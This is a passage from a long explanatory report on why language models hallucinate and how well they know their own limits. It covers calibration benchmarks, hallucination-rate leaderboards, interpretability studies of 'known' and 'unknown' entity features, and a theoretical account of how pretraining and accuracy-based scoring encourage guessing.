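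The radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000, less than half, so the cases are evidently hard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising cases that it should pass to a doctor. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often, especially open-weight models and those built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

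The ranking by accuracy has changed quickly. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the first version of the test, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months earlier, the best model had scored about 30%. Claude Fable 5 earned more than three quarters of the radiologists' points under rules that penalize confident errors. A model with no sense of its limits would be unlikely to do that on cases this hard, so The Decoder's conclusion that models still lack any such sense is too strong. As in LudoBench, though, a wrong answer may come from misreading a picture, so the scores are a poor measure of medical knowledge.

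Şenol and colleagues tested the knowledge boundary more directly, with questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer. Their September 2026 benchmark has 3,000 questions, divided equally among invented people, places and ideas; events after the model's training data ended; very obscure facts; and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer. When the researchers restored the missing answers, the models could nearly always find them, so their failures on those documents didn't come from poor reading.

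A program sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged right answers and unhedged wrong answers. The researchers calculated three scores from these.

- Restraint, E₁, is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- Avoidance of confident errors, E₂, is 1 minus the share of unhedged wrong answers.
- Calibration, E₃, is 1 minus the ECE of the unhedged answers.

The overall Epistemic Honesty Quotient weights them by importance, as the researchers judged it:

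EHQ = 0.30 × E₁ + 0.45 × E₂ + 0.25 × E₃

Among 14 models, the result ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 5, and four Claude models took the top four places. Models often ranked differently on different parts of the test. GPT-5.4 mini had the second-lowest restraint and the second-best calibration, which means it answered too readily but its confidence percentages were relatively informative. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented names but first on documents with missing answers, so recognizing gaps in training is evidently a different skill from noticing gaps in a text.

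Apart from any effect on calibration, the formula gives a model more credit for abstaining than for correctly stating an obscure fact without hedging. An abstention raises both E₁ and E₂, so it contributes 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 of a point, divided by the number of questions. An unhedged right answer raises only E₂, so it contributes 0.45, divided by the same number. This makes sense for invented names, where no right answer exists, but it means the quotient partly measures how reluctant a model is to answer. The models also had to answer without reasoning, unlike most current systems in everyday use. The researchers found that their automatic sorting exaggerated the differences between models compared with human judges.

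Şenol and colleagues also found that stated confidence is unreliable when a model abstains. They told models to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no factual answer, but the share of abstentions that came with a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, depending on the model. Some models reported 1, and others figures such as 0.95. A model that writes "I don't know" and then "95% confident" is probably rating its decision to abstain. Averaging these figures with the rest would therefore show severe overconfidence in replies that made no claim. The researchers made this mistake in earlier versions of their method, and now calculate calibration from unhedged answers only.

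### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The most widely reported figures for current models come from the Omniscience index. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An AI system wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the index adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalize abstentions. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

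With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. Of the three imaginary models, A and C answer everything and score 60 − 40 = 20, while B abstains on its 30% questions and scores 45 − 5 = 40. A and C get the same score despite A's accurate estimate and C's extreme overconfidence, because both lead to the same decisions. The index therefore measures knowledge and the willingness to abstain in the right places more than calibration.

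Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partly or not at all. A and C have a rate of 100% because they never abstain, and B has a rate of 5 / 55, or about 9%. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that half of all its answers are false.

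The leading scores have risen steeply in a year.

| Date | Top model | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 88% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 55% |
| Early November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% |

The 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which notes that only four of 40 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* attributes Fable 5's lead to greater accuracy, since its hallucination rate was average. The latest row is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the table's last step understates the improvement.

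A model's score and hallucination rate together determine its shares of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, on a harder set. Accuracy barely changed, but most of the errors became abstentions or partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about one in four of its attempts is wrong, compared with roughly one in 14 for Carbon.

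Carbon's result is hard to reconcile with the view of Yona and colleagues that developers have mostly added knowledge and done little to improve models' awareness of its limits. A model with a typical AUROC could reduce its errors that far only by withholding a large share of its right answers. Carbon may have withheld that many, and might get far more than 59% right if it had to answer every question. A run in which it must always answer is needed to tell how much of its low error rate comes from better discrimination and how much from greater caution.

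A hallucination rate can mislead when it is reported without accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a very small model that is unlikely to know much, and it can achieve such a rate only by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the newer version, at 4%, but its score wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

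New models don't always hallucinate less. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5 answered more often when unsure, and enough of those answers were right to raise its score. Grok 4.5 also hallucinated more than its predecessor, whereas Muse Spark 1.1 nearly halved its rate by abstaining more. Developers can evidently choose how willing a model is to guess, within limits set by how well it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

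The progress probably isn't due to models memorising test questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its published and private questions, and the average scores differed by only 0.2 points. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the figures are much higher than the error rates most users would meet. The hallucination rate also counts hedged wrong answers together with unhedged ones.

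### Rules and whole subjects

Most of these questions concern isolated facts. None of the 20 subject groups in the test by Şenol and colleagues is about rules, and the Omniscience index scores its questions one at a time, even in law. The closest the LifeEval study comes to testing rules is a set of law school puzzles, where each question states its own rules and the model has to work out what follows from them. The models were overconfident on these puzzles, but the puzzles test whether a model can judge its use of a rule it is given, not one it has to remember.

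A wrong belief about a rule affects every answer that depends on it, which violates the scores' assumption that each question gives independent evidence. If 40 of 100 chess questions depend on the en passant rule, a model that has the rule wrong will get many of those 40 wrong, with the same confidence in each. The 100 questions then provide much less information than 100 independent ones would, and a different selection of questions could make the same model look excellent or very poor at judging its own knowledge.

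Hardly any test asks a model whether it understands a whole game or subject, which is what a learner means by "do you know the rules?" The Carnegie Mellon researchers came close when they had chatbots predict their total quiz scores. Michael and colleagues explain why confidence in single answers can't replace such a prediction. Someone can overestimate their ability or be too certain that a particular belief is true, and a question about one answer mixes the two. A student who is sure she failed an exam she passed, for example, has underestimated herself but is also too certain. Michael and colleagues suggest asking for an expected score on a whole test and how certain that estimate is.

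## What models represent internally about what they know

A low AUROC, the discrimination score, shows that a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but it doesn't show why. The model may have no internal signal that it doesn't know something, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer. In models whose internal activity they can read and alter, researchers have found a clear signal for unfamiliar names and a much weaker one for false statements about familiar things.

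### Declining by default

A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Some patterns in those numbers, called features, appear whenever the text involves a certain idea, such as basketball or a first name. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

This kind of tracing showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, handles a question about a person it has never heard of. When researchers asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features switch on whenever someone addresses the model as an assistant, whatever the question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for sport made the model more likely to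 name a sport, but their effect was too weak to prevent the apology.

The same question about Michael Jordan activates features specific to Jordan. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". So the model declines by default and answers when something signals that it knows, which means it doesn't have to detect its ignorance to abstain. The researchers tested this account by changing the features.

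| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" | Still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The third result doesn't fit the account, and the researchers usually had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get an effect, so they probably found only part of the mechanism.

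The last row concerns an error that the model made unprompted. It credited the AI researcher Karpathy with a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known answer" features, which was enough to suppress the refusal. These features responded to his familiar name, although the question required a particular fact about him. Once the model had started to answer, it gave a plausible guess.

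### Known and unknown names

That account rests on a few prompts to one model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on many basketball players, films, cities and songs, using Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four types and another to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

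The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a well-known player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

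The "unknown" feature also affects how the model looks up facts. To recall a fact, later layers normally attend to the name and extract what the model has stored about it. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention, even for names the model knew.

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and told it to reply yes or no. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the "known" and "unknown" features shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. So in this small model, the recognition signal affected whether it answered a question much more than what it claimed about its own knowledge.

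Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a similar split in basic addition. When it adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description was poor evidence of how it adds. The model presumably learned it from texts in which people explain addition, and learned to add separately.

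### A signal that doesn't stop the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models with a sign of their ignorance still answer. They gave ten small open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a text from which the answer was missing. Just before the model wrote its first word, the researchers compared the scores it gave to possible openings:

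Δ = score of the best opening for an answer − score of the best opening for an abstention

The rule that a model answers when Δ is zero or more and abstains when it is negative matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about what they couldn't answer. But Δ favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

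By turning parts of each network up and down, the researchers found that typically about 5% of its components accounted for the decision to answer or abstain. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones, where they often fail to reverse a decision that has already built up. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

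A small added program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models themselves, and wrongful refusals fell to 13%. The models' internal activity therefore contained more information about their limits than their decisions reflected. But the study covers only questions that can't be answered, so it doesn't show that any such signal exists when a model recalls an answerable fact or rule incorrectly.

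A model can also detect an invented name without acting on it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, trained a classifier on the activity of Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer onwards, it perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. The test was fairly easy, since some of the names, such as "Norlandia", sound made up. But when the researchers added the pattern that best distinguished the two groups to the model's activity, the model refused less often and invented more. Multiplying the strength of a feature that responds to unrecognised names by up to fifty had no effect on refusals.

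That last result seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who got nearly 100% refusals from the same model. The results may differ because the teams intervened at different layers. Galeone and colleagues used a feature from layer 22 of 26, while the features Ferrando and colleagues found most useful were in the middle of the network, where more layers remain to process a change.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested models on questions about Polish people and places. In a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, adding or subtracting a pattern that marks familiarity at a single layer could raise refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or cut refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. Gemma 4 12B was the only model in the study that declined questions unprompted. Qwen3 14B also had a signal that separated real from invented names, but it answered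 every question about little-known Polish names with confident inventions, so the signal alone evidently doesn't make a model abstain. Even for the most popular tenth of the names, only 16% of Qwen3 14B's answers were correct.

### Confidence in a particular answer

A model may recognise a name and still be unsure of the fact. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence in a particular answer to decide whether to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose an option every time and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave the chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.

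They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the model that some might have no correct answer, although they all did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round was the main predictor of when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, and ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

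GPT-4o still chose poorly when to abstain. It abstained on 337 of the 637 questions it had answered correctly in the first round (53%) and 229 of the 363 it had answered incorrectly (63%). Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. With a signal that accurate, abstaining on the same number of questions by a strict confidence cut-off would leave more than 80% of the remaining answers right. GPT-4o therefore based its abstentions only partly on its confidence.

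To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, because outsiders can't alter the internal activity of GPT-4o. They took 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, and calculated the average difference in its activity between the two sets. On 500 other questions, Gemma normally abstained 28.2% of the time. Adding the difference to its activity at full strength lowered this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. The accuracy of the answers Gemma gave stayed between 54% and 59%.

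The experiment shows that a change inside the model can control how often it abstains, but that change may involve more than confidence. The researchers picked the "confident" questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the added pattern may partly represent a willingness to answer. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and a quarter to a change in the rule for when to abstain.

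In a final experiment, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more often, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

The models' ratings of their own earlier answers also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, though they were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, the activity just before the answer contained information about both measures of confidence, but it only weakly predicted whether the answer would be right (AUROC 0.59). Gemma's decision to abstain therefore followed an internal estimate that was often wrong.

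### Recalling something and being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain such poor estimates by arguing that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it learned, and is a much weaker sign of whether the result is true. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and worked, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The false answer comes from a real association, and the model retrieves it in much the same way as a true one. The paper makes the same kind of mistake when it gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a correct completion, since he taught there but studied elsewhere.

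The researchers gave two open models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), 12,293 prompts of this kind. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average right answer, they counted the mistake as an association error. Otherwise they treated it as a guess with little connection to the subject. They then tested how well various signals in Llama distinguished each kind of mistake from right answers. The figures are AUROCs.

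| Signal | Association errors | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Internal activity at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The signals detected guesses well, but the model's own probabilities were no use at all for telling association errors from right answers. Similarly, after the researchers trained Llama to decline questions on which it had guessed, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to association errors.

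Association errors, which look like knowledge, made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, so most of its errors were detectable. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were association errors and 94% were guesses. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama therefore made far fewer errors about the most popular subjects, but nearly three in ten of those were association errors, compared with about one in a hundred for the least popular. The line between association errors and guesses is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the average for right answers.

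Other evidence suggests that models represent some doubt about the answer itself. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which would still leave many errors unflagged. The same feature responds to news reports in which a cause is unknown or a person's condition is undisclosed, so it seems to represent missing information in general. Yang and Jia trained a probe on general questions, and it predicted a model's retractions better than its errors. This also fits the view that such signals reflect something other than truth.

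### Knowledge that another wording brings out

In the rewording experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if at least one variant of the prompt corrects it, and a confabulation if every variant fails and the model never expresses doubt. The term "semantic illusion" comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah's ark.

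For a typical semantic illusion that the model could answer correctly, only about 17% of rewordings produced the right answer from Gemma 3 12B and 13% from Llama 3.1 8B. A user who rephrased such a question once would usually get another wrong answer.

The label depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. Another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach. However, a single lucky guess also counts as a success, so the model may never have known the answers to some questions labeled as semantic illusions. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

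The distinction affects which remedy works. Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions that they flagged but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Stated doubt was the worst way to detect confabulations, because they contain none. Signals from inside the network detected confabulations more often than they detected semantic illusions.

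These results may fit with those of Cheang and colleagues. A confabulation could often be a guess, which leaves a trace inside the network, while a semantic illusion could arise when a strong association overrides a fact the model also holds. The two teams used different questions and sorted errors differently, so the match is a conjecture. An association error could also persist however the question is worded, for example when a model has learned a false statement.

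### Familiar games and false rules

Most of these experiments test isolated facts, such as those about people and places, so applying their results to rules is an inference. Chess is among the most common games in any model's training text. If recognizing the subject suppresses a refusal, the word "chess" should suppress it for every question about the game, including whether an en passant capture can be delayed. The familiarity signal would then be strongest for well-known games, where a learner least expects a false rule. A model should refuse more readily when asked about an invented game, at least if it has learned to decline questions.

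Models that are familiar with chess also know its rules, as GPT-5's 97% on rule questions shows. Models therefore probably state fewer false rules for famous games, but give less warning when they do. The riskiest games may be those with a familiar name and poorly documented rules. For example, a model could recognise the name "Pax Renaissance" from reviews and shop listings but have hardly seen the game's 247 rules, just as a model recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers.

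Two studies of models' answers support part of this inference. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models' confidence in multiple-choice tests stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the name they chose, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular names to 3% for the most popular. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the tests mostly used popular names as wrong options, so the figure exaggerates how misleading fame is in ordinary use. Even so, the models' confidence didn't fall when they wrongly chose a famous name.

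The other study, *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), is closer to rules because it concerns terms that depend on a definition the model hasn't seen. Games often use such terms, as "adjacent" in *battlebrushes* showed. The study tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence, or disagreement among ten of its answers, predicted its errors. The AUROC was about 0.62 for both. For common words with a new meaning, it fell to 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.56 for disagreement, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A model may therefore show almost no extra uncertainty when it misreads a familiar word in an unfamiliar game.

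Researchers have also looked for signs of rule violations inside networks that play games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examined OthelloGPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello by predicting moves. Simple classifiers applied to its internal activity accurately separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished types of violation. A network's activity can thus indicate that a move is illegal even when the network makes that move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), classifiers perfectly separated board positions that are possible under the game's rules from impossible ones, but the model didn't act on the difference. It had never been trained to, and simple piece counts explained part of the difference, so the paper presents the result only as an illustration.

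Both studies compare moves or positions with the true rules, and neither has a model state a rule. If a chatbot had learned a false version of the en passant rule, its internal activity might well mark a capture made too late as legal, because the capture would fit everything the chatbot had learned about the rule.

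## How pretraining and scoring produce confident errors

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why training leaves models prone to error. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers have worked, released a first version in September 2025. The researchers argue that pretraining leads models to produce plausible falsehoods even if the training text contains none, and that most tests of models then reward guessing.

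In November 2025, three chatbots gave different answers when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A real organisation with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain, a film and television body. None of the chatbots abstained or asked for context, as a reliable human assistant would have.

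### Marking statements is easier than writing them

A program could learn to classify statements as valid or invalid from labelled examples, half of them valid statements from the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A language model gets no such labels and has to produce valid statements itself. This is harder, because the model must in effect judge every statement it might write. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this intuition.

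Any language model can do the marking, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. The model marks a statement valid if the statement's probability is above 1/E, and false otherwise. The share of statements that it marks wrongly is its misclassification rate. Every pretrained model then obeys this limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

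The error rate is the chance that something the model writes is false. V/E is tiny for most facts because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks valid and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of marking mistake separately. If the model marks a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E and writes it that often. The statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the marking test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's writing error rate as to its marking error rate. Suppose the true statements that the model marks false make up a share m of the training text, and therefore m/2 of the test. If δ is near zero, the model must also put a probability of about m on statements below the cut-off. True statements can account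 for at most V/E of that, and the rest is on errors.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and we ignore "I don't know" as a reply, a model with nothing to go on gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, one over the number of wrong dates, so the model marks every date false. That includes the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the model's misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

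The argument depends on δ being small. Pretraining adjusts a model to give real text the highest probability it can. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole statements, not how sure the model sounds.

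A model can avoid all errors if it gives up on predicting text well. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider a model that writes only "I don't know". It never errs, but its δ is close to 1 because real text rarely consists of that sentence. OpenAI's first version describes a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem therefore allows for systems that never err, but it implies that a model can't closely imitate varied text without making some errors, even if the text is free of errors and includes many abstentions.

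### Facts that appear once

To quantify this, the researchers need to know how many facts a model could not have learned. They use Alan Turing's method of estimating how often something new will turn up from how many things have turned up exactly once. If a birdwatcher has listed 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones recorded of their species, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list.

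The singleton rate applies this to training text. It is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

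Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point. The next term, which depends on N, can lower the bound by more than the 20% example suggests. With a million examples it is nearly 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples it shrinks to 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%.

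The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the fact that a model's output about an unseen birthday can't depend on the true date. The date can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, and then no way of marking dates as right or wrong does better on average than a coin toss. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so this estimate is close to the best that such a model can achieve.

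The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times, with 20 people appearing once and ten people appearing eight times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise applies when users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would get more wrong answers.

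Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film credits. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false credits rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate of false credits rose more slowly than the share of facts seen once partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also increased.

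They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training cut false statements by about 40% but made calibration worse, the trade-off the theory predicts. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%.

### Rules that every model has read

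The singleton rate can't explain an error about a rule that appears thousands of times in the training data. If no fact in a category appears only once, the theorem sets no lower limit on errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, for example. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also found "no statistical reason" for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a pattern that a model can learn. A model has to read the en passant rule somewhere, but any model has read it many times, and the rule then determines whether a particular capture is legal.

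Inventing academic references was also one of the best-known errors of early chatbots, even though most publications appear in many places, such as reference lists and personal web pages. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, meaning a network that represents a category of facts badly, however often the facts occur. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Invented references have fallen sharply since 2023, which fits this explanation because most of the publications were already in the training text before then.

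Their theory also covers poor models. A model's error rate is at least about twice the lowest misclassification rate that its type of network could reach with the best possible weights. The researchers illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which chose each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, and more training text wouldn't help.

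A chess program has a similar problem if it judges en passant captures only by where the pieces stand. It can't tell whether the enemy pawn made its two-square advance on the last move, when the capture is legal, or earlier, when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, it gets half of them wrong. Language models can read the list of moves, so they don't have this limitation by design. But a model that has learned to associate en passant with two pawns side by side, and gives little weight to the timing, would make the same mistake even if it had read the rule many times.

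Errors in counting letters are an example of mistakes caused by a poor model. The first version of OpenAI's paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The two models presumably had similar training text, so the difference lay in how R1 used what it had learned.

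Leading models show a similar gap between storing facts and using them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Missing training text can't explain these errors, since the models had stored the facts. Models still recalled popular facts more easily, so rarity may cause some errors even after a model has learned a fact.

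Some false rules probably have other causes that the researchers list. Models can reproduce errors in their training text, so a widespread misunderstanding among players may become a model's rule. A question can also differ from anything in the training text. The researchers give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" Gary Smith's question about which way to rotate a tic-tac-toe board is similar, because it also implies a difference that doesn't exist.

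### Rules that hardly anyone has written down

Rarity better explains errors about obscure games and unusual exceptions. Some rules of Pax Renaissance, for example, may appear only in the rulebook. But the singleton theorem assumes that each question has many possible answers and that the right one is random. A yes-or-no question about a rule has one wrong answer, so the term 2/E equals 2 and the theorem gives no useful lower limit on the error rate. A model that guessed would also be right half the time, whereas it would almost never guess a birthday correctly.

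Game designers reuse ideas, so rules aren't random, and a model that has read about many games can make an educated guess about a new one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to educated guesses, though in materials science and genetics rather than games. If a model's unseen but plausible statements are true with an average probability of γ, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for every false one, or one for one at γ = 1/2. If the same holds for board games, a model can fill the gaps in its knowledge of a rulebook with a mixture of real and invented rules that look equally sensible. LudoBench's examples of invented constraints are consistent with this, although they don't show how the models arrived at them.

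Partial knowledge of a subject can make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to work out how far to trust its answer. By the same reasoning, a model might be more misleading about a game it has read a little about than about one it has never encountered.

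### Why guessing pays

These theorems describe a model straight out of pretraining, not the assistant people use. Post-training moves the model away from imitating text and can make it less calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training with rewards, but matched it less closely afterwards. In the theory, a model must lose some calibration to make fewer errors. A developer could therefore train a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise have to guess.

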